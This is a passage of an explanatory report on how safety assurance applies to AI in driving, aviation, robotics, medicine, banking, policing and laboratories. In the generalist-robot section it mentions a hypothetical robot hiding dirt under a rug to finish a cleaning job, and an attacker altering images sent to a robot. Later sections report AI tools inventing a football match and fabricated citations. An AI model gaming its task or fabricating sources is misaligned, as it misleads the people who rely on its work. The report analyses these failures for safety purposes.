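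The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Jacobs raises this objection in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* and adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance. This only partly answers the objection, because the analysis, which the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, controls for the age of the car but not for the state of the driver.

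### What the results say about a new city

The combined figures are strong evidence for the places where Waymo has driven longest, but weaker evidence elsewhere. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would change the result greatly.

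Good results from a new city need the same caution. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles, which it shows as a reduction of 100 per cent. The human benchmark there is 0.22 per million miles:

0.22 × 8.6 ≈ 1.9 expected crashes

e^(−1.9) ≈ 0.15

A fleet as dangerous as the human benchmark would also have about a 15 per cent chance of recording zero such crashes. In Los Angeles, where the benchmark implies about ten, a count of zero is very unlikely to be due to luck.

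Both comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in late 2025. They don't cover other companies either, because operators have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo published enough mileage for the IIHS researchers to calculate a rate.

Driving systems can differ greatly in safety. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human crash rate. A regulator therefore could not use Waymo's record to approve driverless cars in general.

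### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on identical requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month, but the secretary of the working group that drafted them gave the news agency AFP an expected date of January 2027.

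The rules rely on methods that earlier industries developed. A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must record safety data in each vehicle and report problems after the vehicles enter service. It must also describe the operating domain, including its geographic limits, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which summarises the draft. Amendments from June require manufacturers to explain how the driving system responds to failures, for example with backup equipment, and to document the limits of their simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

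The same rules cover cars, buses and lorries. Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer at the University of Warwick who welcomed the rules, calls them "use-case agnostic" in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The requirements are general, like those in IEC 61508, but each manufacturer has to apply them to one system and one operating domain.

The rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human, but they set no maximum crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they interpret this standard, so two companies could choose different comparisons and both comply. This avoids a single number that would suit a motorway lorry but not a city taxi. However, it makes an approval reliable only if the assessor judges the safety case well.

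Countries are adding their own requirements. China's mandatory standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It requires a partly automated system to bring the car to a safe state if the driver does not take over when prompted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley's lawyers thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

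### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities are more cautious, partly because their software rules require developers to trace code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed once they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. The agency proposes to start with lower-risk uses and learn from them.

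The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists a crew or works alongside them, but excludes models that keep learning in flight. Developers have to define an operating domain for the learned component as well as for the aircraft. In November 2025 EASA began turning this guidance into formal requirements. A large pretrained model could in principle meet them, but its developer would first have to limit it to a task narrow enough to specify and test.

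### Robots that take open-ended instructions

Under ISO 10218, the manufacturer of an industrial robot makes it safe as a machine, and the company that installs it assesses the risks of the particular task. If a robot will cook, clean or repair a tap on request, the installer has no particular task to assess.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, explain why the usual mathematics does not help much. Robot engineers traditionally define safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of certain physical states. If x(t) is the state at time t and F is the set of unsafe states, the requirement is:

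x(t) ∉ F, for every t

For a factory arm, F might include every state in which the arm touches a worker with too much force. Engineers have used this definition for decades to prove that drones and robot arms stay within limits. But a home robot could move gently and accurately while handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, or while mixing bleach with ammonia when asked to clean the kitchen. To include these dangers in F, engineers would need to describe what objects are for and who is in the room, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such case.

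They call these failures of "semantic safety" and group them with physical ones as hazards that depend on context. They treat two other kinds of risk separately. The first is that a robot may do something its users or society would not want, such as hiding dirt under a rug to finish a cleaning job. The second is that somebody may misuse or attack it. For instance, a robot that depends on a remote data centre could receive images from which an attacker has removed a warning sign.

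Their proposals cover the robot's whole life cycle, from training data to hardware. Hardware matters because a robot without a sense of smell cannot tell that milk has gone off, whatever model it runs. A robot could ask a person for help when it is unsure, but constant questions would make it useless. Automatic guards could block dangerous actions, but a guard for a robot with thousands of possible tasks needs to understand nearly as much as the robot does. Bloomfield and Rushby found the same difficulty with guards that need AI themselves.

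The paper reports no experiments, and its examples are hypothetical. Sinha and colleagues expect safety cases for such robots to rely heavily on simulation and question-and-answer tests, because testing dangerous situations in real homes would put people at risk. They acknowledge that these tests are not yet trustworthy enough. A robotaxi company can compare its crashes with millions of human ones, but no comparable record exists of how often people hurt someone while doing chores such as tidying a kitchen.

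A manufacturer could avoid much of the problem by selling the robot for only a few tasks. A robot that only loads a dishwasher still has to handle knives and broken glass safely, but its engineers can list those hazards. European law also gives manufacturers a reason to keep the protective functions simple. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment where machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. A robot may not need this assessment if its learned model only plans tasks and conventional circuits limit its force.

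### When software becomes a medical device

In American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Officials judge this "intended use" from the maker's claims and labelling, and can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it. A model advertised for detecting skin cancer is a device, but the same model sold as a general assistant may not be, even if thousands of people send it photographs of their moles to check for cancer.

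OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. That month it announced a separate health section, which it said was not for diagnosis or treatment. The disclaimer does not settle whether the product is legally a medical device, because the FDA can also consider the rest of the company's conduct. But the legal test starts from what the company intends, whereas a hazard analysis would start from foreseeable use, which clearly includes people asking a chatbot for a diagnosis.

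A randomised study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows why that use needs its own assessment. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details or did not follow good suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing the models alone would not have revealed the gap.

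Since 2016, American law has also exempted some programs that make recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can review the basis for each recommendation and the program does not analyse medical images or signals. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of this exemption for programs that suggest a single option where only one is medically appropriate. The exemption relies on doctors having time to check the recommendations. It is also awkward to apply to language models, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

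### Generative AI and planned changes at the FDA

The FDA had authorised about a thousand devices with AI by late 2024, nearly all of them for narrow jobs such as finding a bleed on a brain scan. Its advisers on digital health met that November to discuss generative AI. One difficulty was that a device maker may build on another company's model without knowing what data it was trained on or when it will change. The advisers met again in November 2025 to consider generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised.

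Companies have put broad models into narrow products. In early 2025 the Israeli company Aidoc obtained FDA clearance for software that flags rib fractures on CT scans. The software is built on a large model that Aidoc had trained for many kinds of scan. The broader model may make the next product cheaper to develop, but the clearance covers only rib fractures.

In December 2022, Congress gave device makers a way to get future changes approved in advance, and the FDA explained how in guidance two years later. A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and the methods for developing and testing them, and it assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

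For example, the maker of a fracture detector could plan to retrain it for new models of scanner and specify the accuracy it must reach before release. Extending the detector to lung tumours would change its intended use and fall outside the plan. Such a plan deals well with the problem of a model changing without notice to the customer, as long as the device maker controls the model. A maker that rents a general-purpose model from a developer can promise to test each new version, but it cannot describe in advance what the developer will change.

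### Two safety cases for one note-taking tool

The National Health Service in England divides safety work between the supplier of an IT system and the organisation that uses it. Under the DCB0129 standard, the supplier analyses the hazards of its product and writes a safety case. Under DCB0160, a hospital or medical practice does the same for its own use of the product. Each must keep a hazard log and have a clinical safety officer, a registered health professional who approves the work. Both standards are mandatory under a 2012 law.

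The pairing works much like assumptions of use, except that the buyer must write down its own reasoning as well as check the supplier's conditions. Suppose a tool listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The supplier can measure how often the draft leaves out an allergy and make the tool highlight drugs it recorded with low confidence. The supplier may then state that a clinician must read every draft before saving it. The hospital has to consider whether a doctor who sees a patient every ten minutes will do that, and what happens when the tool is used in a noisy emergency department or with an interpreter in the room.

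NHS England applied both standards to AI note-taking tools in guidance published in April 2025. Under the guidance, a tool that only turns speech into text is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is, and its supplier must then register it with the medicines regulator. Two months later, NHS England's chief clinical information officer warned hospitals and practices that some of them were using tools that did not meet the requirements. Doctors had adopted these tools before they met the standards, which is easy to do when a tool runs on a phone.

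### Language models in clinical use

Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested two such tools in a randomised trial, which Lukac and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla, or to their usual way of working. The trial lasted two months and covered about 72,000 consultations. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group, while DAX Copilot made no clear difference.

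Doctors who used either tool said clinically significant mistakes appeared "occasionally", and they reported one mild harm to a patient. The trial was much too short to measure rare harms. It also relied on busy doctors to notice mistakes, so any omission they missed would not appear in the results.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' decisions. The tool ran OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in the background of the patient record and showed green when it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. The clinician made the final decision. In 2025, Korom and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among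 clinicians with the tool.

That is encouraging for a general-purpose model with a carefully defined role. But the reviewers judged written records, and the tool may have improved what clinicians wrote down as well as what they did. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were not clearly more likely to report feeling better. The result also comes from 15 clinics, with their own common illnesses and their managers' way of introducing the tool, so a hospital in another country would need its own evidence.

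### How much generality is left

Both sectors kept most of the established method by limiting the model to a specific task. They differ most in how well anyone can check the result.

| | Robotaxi | Medical device with a language model | General chatbot asked about health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated function | Drive passengers | A named medical use | None |
| Stated setting | Roads, speeds and weather | Patients, users and equipment | None |
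| If it fails | Stop somewhere safe | A clinician may notice | The user may notice |
| Evidence from use | Crashes per mile | Reported incidents and occasional trials | Studies by outside researchers |

Robotaxi crashes are hard to miss, and a company that knows its mileage can calculate a crash rate. But no one is automatically alerted when an AI-written summary leaves out a patient's allergy, so a hospital could have a higher rate of dangerous failures than a robotaxi fleet without knowing it. Medicine also has a weaker fallback, because a car can often stop by itself, whereas most medical tools rely on a tired professional who has come to expect the drafts to be correct.

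The drawback in both sectors is that approval covers only a small part of what the model can do. Waymo needs new evidence to drive on freeways or in snow, and a device maker needs a new application to cover another disease. Vehicle makers cannot avoid this work by leaving their product's purpose unstated, but chatbot developers can, so medical regulation is strictest for companies that say their software is for medical use.

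Vehicle regulators may soon adopt a division of duties similar to the English one. On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed further changes to the UN driving rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The changes would separate the responsibilities of the company that designs a driving system from those of the company that operates the fleet. They would also require a recovery plan for a failure that affects the whole fleet at once.

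## Finance, government and science: checks by the organisation that uses the model

A bank can usually start using a new lending model without a regulator's approval, although large banks do need approval for the models that set their capital requirements. Police forces and university laboratories can usually start using a chatbot without approval too. In all three cases, the organisation that uses the model has to find its faults. Banks have the most detailed method for doing this, but it depends on the model's output being a number.

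### How a bank checks a model

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, often called SR 11-7, in 2011. American banks used it for 15 years. The guidance defines model risk as the risk of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. A sound model of mortgage defaults among salaried workers could mislead a bank that applied it to shopkeepers, much as code that worked on Ariane 4 failed on the faster Ariane 5.

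The work starts with an inventory of every model the bank uses, is building or has recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, the products it is for, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, and the people responsible for it. It also gives the dates of past and planned validation and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry. Because the inventory records how each model may be used, it gives the bank something close to the operating domain of a self-driving car.

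Validation comes next, normally before the bank first uses the model. Validators check whether its theory makes sense and whether the data represent the bank's own customers. They change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, then try extreme values to find where the model stops working. If they find serious faults, the bank should reject the model or use it only within tight limits.

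The people who check a model should generally have no part in building or using it and no stake in the result. The agencies call this work "effective challenge" and say the checkers need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. They add that users' complaints aren't enough, because a trader, for example, is less likely to question a model when its errors are in the trader's favour.

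The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use and reviews it at least once a year. Staff check that the data are still accurate, compare the results with those of other models, and count how often employees override the output. If employees override it often, or make better decisions when they do, the model probably needs rebuilding.

Banks also compare forecasts with what happened, which they call back-testing. Suppose that a trading model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. Over a year of 250 trading days, the bank should expect:

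250 × 1/100 = 2.5 days

If a bank's losses exceed its risk model's estimate on 10 or more days in a year, the model is almost certainly wrong, because a correct model would do that badly in only about 3 years out of 10,000. This assumes that the days are independent, but losses tend to come in runs, so regulators also ask banks to look for clusters.

Back-testing is weaker for loans because a bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have done. If a model leads the bank to refuse good customers, the mistake won't show up in its record of defaults.

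The agencies based this approach on supervisory and industry experience, and they give no figures on how many bad decisions it prevents. Its main strength is that the bank must state a purpose for each model and have someone independent check whether the model serves that purpose.

### What replaced the guidance in 2026

The agencies withdrew the 2011 text on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, keeps the title and most of the method but is less demanding.

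| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence of validators | Generally no role in building or using the model | Enough to stay objective, with rigour mattering more than structure |
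| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance. They can still act if the bank's poor control of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that take actions with little supervision. The agencies excluded them because they are new and changing fast, and left each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed on 1 May that the guidance covers only traditional models and basic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

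If a neural network scores a mortgage applicant's chance of default and a language model summarises the applicant's file for the loan officer, the guidance covers the score but not the summary, although either could lead the bank to refuse the loan. This gap is older than the footnote, because the 2011 definition already required a quantitative output. The 2011 guidance said only that banks should also put methods that were more qualitative through a "rigorous control process".

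Supervisors paid attention to generative AI in the meantime. By June, examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and sanctions checks and to say whether they had "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published its own questions and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

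In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for all AI, whatever its capability, under an executive order of that autumn. The framework has 16 components, including permitted use, testing, suppliers and independent challenge.

Examiners are to judge a system mainly by what would happen if it failed. A simple program that can move customers' money may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a scoring method that considers how serious a decision is, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data are, and whether staff can trace the reasons for an output. The OCC's examples put real-time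 credit decisions in the highest of four tiers and AI that assists an underwriter in the tier below.

Like a hazard analysis, this approach starts from how the model is used. But the framework creates no new requirements, and its tiers have no compulsory formula or fixed set of controls, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. An examiner now has a list of things to ask about a loan summary, but the bank still has no agreed test that the summary must pass.

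### Validating a model the bank did not build

Banks have bought models from outside suppliers for decades, and supervisors have never accepted the supplier's assurances as a substitute for validation. Under the 2011 guidance, the supplier was to explain the design, share test results and state the model's limits. The bank then had to validate its own use of the model, monitor the results on its own customers, and plan for the supplier going out of business. Where the code was secret, the bank could rely more on testing how the outputs changed with the inputs and on comparisons with other models. The 2026 text keeps the principle, allows for cases where the bank never sees the code or the data, and lets either the bank or an outside party do the validation.

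Some of these checks transfer well to a rented language model. A validator could give it a loan file twice, the second time with one line moved or a different surname, and compare the summaries. But a summary isn't a prediction, so the validator can't check it against later events. Instead, someone has to read a set of files first and decide which lines from each file the summary must include.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model makes a serious omission in fewer than 1 file in 1,000, the bank needs to test it on about 3,000 files in a row without finding one. The arithmetic is the same as for the pedestrian detector. If the supplier replaces the model four times a year, the bank needs about 12,000 such tests a year. It can reuse the same files only if nobody has tuned the model or its instructions to them. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents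 In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC warns in its framework that validation at one point in time may be insufficient when outputs vary from run to run or a third party changes the model.

Supervisors have also begun to look beyond the individual bank, whose validators can't see how many competitors rent the same model. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

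### Four checks that a narrow task made possible

Banks at least have staff whose job is to question models. Relins and Birks (2026), both at the University of Leeds, argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that police forces are relying on checks that no longer work. Their paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

They begin with AI built for one task, such as estimating whether a person will reoffend. Its developers train it on past cases in which they know what happened, so they have to decide what a correct answer is before they can build anything. That decision makes four properties checkable:

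- accuracy, because developers can compare predictions with known outcomes and calculate an error rate;
- bias, because they can calculate the error rate separately for each ethnic group, sex or age;
- explanation, because they can vary one input at a time, such as the number of previous convictions, and see how far the score moves;
- accountability, because the tool produces one score, so the force can state what the score contributes and which officer answers for the decision.

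If such a tool wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless people in one group and 20 per cent in another, anyone with the records can find the gap. Findings about one force's tool are also useful to other forces, since the task is the same. And narrow tools are slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough for auditors to keep up with. Relins and Birks don't claim that this made narrow tools safe, and they cite well-known failures in facial recognition and the prediction of reoffending. But researchers could find those failures because they could measure the tools' errors.

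A police force can create a new tool from a general-purpose model by writing a prompt. An officer who uses such a tool to summarise a report about a child at risk skips every stage at which a developer would have had to define success.

Accuracy is not enough to judge the summary by, because every sentence may be true and the summary may still mislead by leaving out an earlier visit to the house. There is no agreed standard for judging such a text. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein of AI-written computer programs, chosen because automatic tests could check them. Programs that passed the tests were often still unfit for use.

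Bias shifts to the wording of summaries, where a model might describe one man as "aggressive" and another, who behaved the same way, as "distressed". Counting the model's errors will not reveal this, and nobody has time to read thousands of summaries closely enough to notice. Asking the model directly may not reveal it either. Bai and colleagues found in 2025 that models which passed standard bias tests still linked race with crime and weapons when the researchers tested them indirectly.

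Language models make explanations easier to get and less reliable. A model will give reasons for anything it writes, but experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 showed that the stated reasons often left out what had determined the answer. Relins and Birks consider this worse than giving no reasons, because an officer may believe the stated ones. A police force that rents its model cannot look inside it to check whether the reasons are accurate.

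A fluent report weakens accountability because it reads like a colleague's work, whereas an officer treats a score as something to weigh. In a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that techniques which made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### Experts, reviewers and "low-stakes" uses

Police guidance mostly recommends expert evaluation before use and human review afterwards. Relins and Birks reject both. They say the criteria, methods and earlier findings that an expert needs do not yet exist for general-purpose models in policing.

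They argue that an officer who reviews a score adds knowledge that the tool lacks, such as what the suspect's neighbour said, but an officer who reviews a summary has to read the file to know whether it is right. The summary therefore either saves no time or goes unchecked.

They also distrust the common advice to save close scrutiny for high-stakes uses. A summary of an incident may look like office work, but a supervisor may then use it to decide whether a child needs protection. They want forces to prefer narrow tools where those can do the job, and to stop using general-purpose models in operations until there is evidence for each task. They want an independent national body to produce that evidence.

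### How strong the argument is

Relins and Birks report no data of their own. The studies they cite support some of their claims, including that models give unreliable reasons, carry hidden associations and can persuade people of false things. None of those studies was of police officers at work. Hackenburg's participants discussed politics with a chatbot, which is quite different from reading a summary of a burglary. Relins and Birks also argue that experts cannot evaluate these models and that human review is incoherent, but these claims are not empirical findings.

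The claim about accuracy is too broad. A police force can give a general-purpose model a narrow question, such as whether a call mentions a weapon. Two officers could label 1,000 past calls, and the force could then calculate error rates for each group of callers, exactly as for a purpose-built tool. It could do this even if, as Relins and Birks argue, a system built on a general-purpose model stays general-purpose however narrowly it is packaged. Their argument does hold for unexpected behaviour, since an odd sentence in a call might make the model do something its testers never saw.

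The dilemma about review also leaves out some options. Checking can be much quicker than writing, as when a summary links each statement to a page in the file. A force could also have officers read one file in twenty in full to estimate the error rate, although that would not help a person whose file went unread. The roles can also be reversed, as in the Nairobi clinics, where clinicians did the work and the model looked for their mistakes, so nobody had to trust text it had written.

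There is also some tension in the proposed pause, because Relins and Birks write that each deployment must generate its own evidence under operational conditions but want that evidence before deployment. A force could resolve this by running a model on live cases and hiding the output from the officers who decide them. The paper's main omission is a comparison with current practice. Tired officers also leave things out of summaries, and if a model would leave out less, a pause would keep the less complete summaries in use.

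A recent British case nevertheless looks much like what they fear. West Midlands Police supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans at a football match in Birmingham in November 2025, and its intelligence included an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told members of parliament that the error came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this and said it came from Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. The invented match was only one of the weaknesses in the force's case, so the ban might have gone ahead without it. But nobody checked the fixture before the force relied on it, though anyone could have done so in a minute.

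### A refunded report and a study of public professionals

Governments also receive errors from the firms they hire. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay Australia's employment department part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

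Rudge found the errors because he knew the field, which fits what Relins and Birks say about reviewers. But a librarian could have found the false references without knowing any welfare law. An organisation can easily catch some of the most embarrassing errors if it assigns someone to check for them.

Few researchers have studied whether public bodies organise such work. In a 2024 article in *Government Information Quarterly*, Delfos and colleagues interviewed public professionals about the risks of machine learning and compared their answers with what one would expect from system safety theory. The interviewees paid little attention to stating safety goals and limits, to building a structure of control around a system, or to how systems drift towards greater risk over time. The study recorded people's views, not how often things went wrong, and it concerned machine learning in general. Still,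 the first two practices are close to those in the 2011 bank guidance, which required written purposes, limits on use and staff who could restrict a model.

### Laboratory rules and laboratory advice

Laboratory safety rules strictly control substances and what people do with them. The American workplace rule for laboratories requires employers to have a written plan for hazardous chemicals that covers working procedures, fume hoods, protective equipment and training. Biologists work at one of four biosafety levels, depending on the organism and the procedure.

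These rules apply regardless of who suggested the experiment. A student who handles acid needs the same gloves whether the instructions came from a professor, a textbook or a chatbot. That is sensible, but no rule requires anyone to test the source of the advice. If a chatbot tells the student to empty nitric acid into a bottle of waste solvent, a mixture that can explode, the student's training is the only safeguard.

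Researchers led from the University of Notre Dame built LabSafety Bench, a test of AI models' advice on laboratory safety, and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, which yield 3,128 open-ended tasks. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70 per cent at identifying hazards. Commercial models did well on the structured questions but had no clear advantage on the open-ended ones. Newer models may do better, and a written test cannot show whether a student would follow bad advice.

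A separate worry is that models might help untrained people do dangerous biology. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this in a laboratory between June and August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

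| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row is four people against five, so we can conclude little from it. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but each of those differences could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

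Hong and colleagues concluded that models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase the number of novices who could complete the work. That is fair, but so few people finished in either group that a trial this size would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The participants also used models that developers have since replaced, and they had a few weeks, while a determined attacker might have a year. A trained biologist might gain more or less from using a model than a novice would.

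The trial is still more informative than another written test. The models' knowledge did not translate directly into better results for their users, as was also the case when people asked chatbots about their symptoms. But Hong's main measure was success at laboratory tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a model's advice makes ordinary laboratory work safer.

### Harms without a common scale

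A model can also damage science without hurting anyone. If it summarises an experiment and leaves out a failed control (a comparison that should have shown no effect but did), other researchers may spend years building on a false result. Safety engineers would struggle to say how severe that harm is.

Safety engineers have scales for injury, which usually run from a minor wound to death. Some scales also include financial loss. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E puts a loss of $10 million or more in the same category as a death. That may suit a programme that can lose an aircraft or its crew, but a bank can lose $10 million in an afternoon of trading. OpenAI's team chose to add discrimination and serious errors of judgement to its scale for Codex. Banks, police forces and universities share no standard that ranks a wrongful refusal against an unlawful arrest or a false finding.

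The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Error in a summary | Who suffers | Can anyone undo it? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own mistake is missing from a loan file | The applicant | The bank can reconsider, but someone else may have bought the house | A complaint |
| A police file includes an assault that never happened | The person officers arrest | A court can order a release, but not give back the time | A defence lawyer |
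| A failed control is missing from an experiment | Other researchers, and perhaps patients | A journal can retract the paper, but others may already have used it | A failed attempt to repeat the work |

Converting everything to money would produce a strange ranking. Suppose that 100 borrowers each pay £3,000 more for a mortgage because of a model's omissions, and that a court awards £5,000 to a person whom police unlawfully hold overnight. The borrowers' total loss of £300,000 would count the same as 60 unlawful detentions. Many people would reject that, because police have to act lawfully however much the compensation costs.

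The OCC's questions about reversibility and consequences could also help a police force or a laboratory rank its own uses of a model. A developer that can fix only one weakness before the next release has a harder choice, because the bank, the police force and the laboratory may each put a different weakness first.

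## Failures that strike many sectors at once

A bank, an airline and a hospital can each analyse their own hazards well and still stop work on the same morning when software they all use fails. Analysts at each organisation know that their own staff depend on the software, but they have little reason to ask who else does. The hospital's analysts likewise have little reason to ask what happens if the nearby hospital that would normally take their patients loses its computers too.

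This is common-cause failure, as when the infusion pump and its alarm read the same sensor. Here, though, the parts that fail together belong to thousands of organisations that may never have dealt with each other.

### The beta factor

Engineers often estimate common-cause failure with a single number, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If p is the chance that one check fails, the chance that two such checks both fail is approximately:

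P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared failures, and the squared term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose that each check fails 1 time in 100. If the checks were independent, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. If 10 per cent of failures are shared, the result is:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925

A third check of the same kind would barely help. All three would fail together about 1 time in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. Once shared failures dominate, engineers gain much more by reducing β than by adding copies.

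Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say the β-factor model is the usual choice because IEC 61508 includes it. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual page). *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts of nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models. The β-factor model is adequate for two computers that run the same program on the same inputs, because they share nearly all their software failures, as Ariane 5's two reference units did.

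### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. More than 8 million computers began to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company's Falcon program looks for attacks while running inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one mistake can crash the whole computer.

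CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature to detect attacks that abuse the channels programs use to communicate. A definitions file listed 21 inputs for it, but the code supplied only 20.
2. Testers used a "wildcard", which accepts any value, for the 21st input. The first files that CrowdStrike sent to customers did the same, so nothing went wrong for months.
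3. One of the new detection rules in July required a specific value for the 21st input.
4. CrowdStrike's checking software also expected 21 inputs, so it approved the file.
5. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

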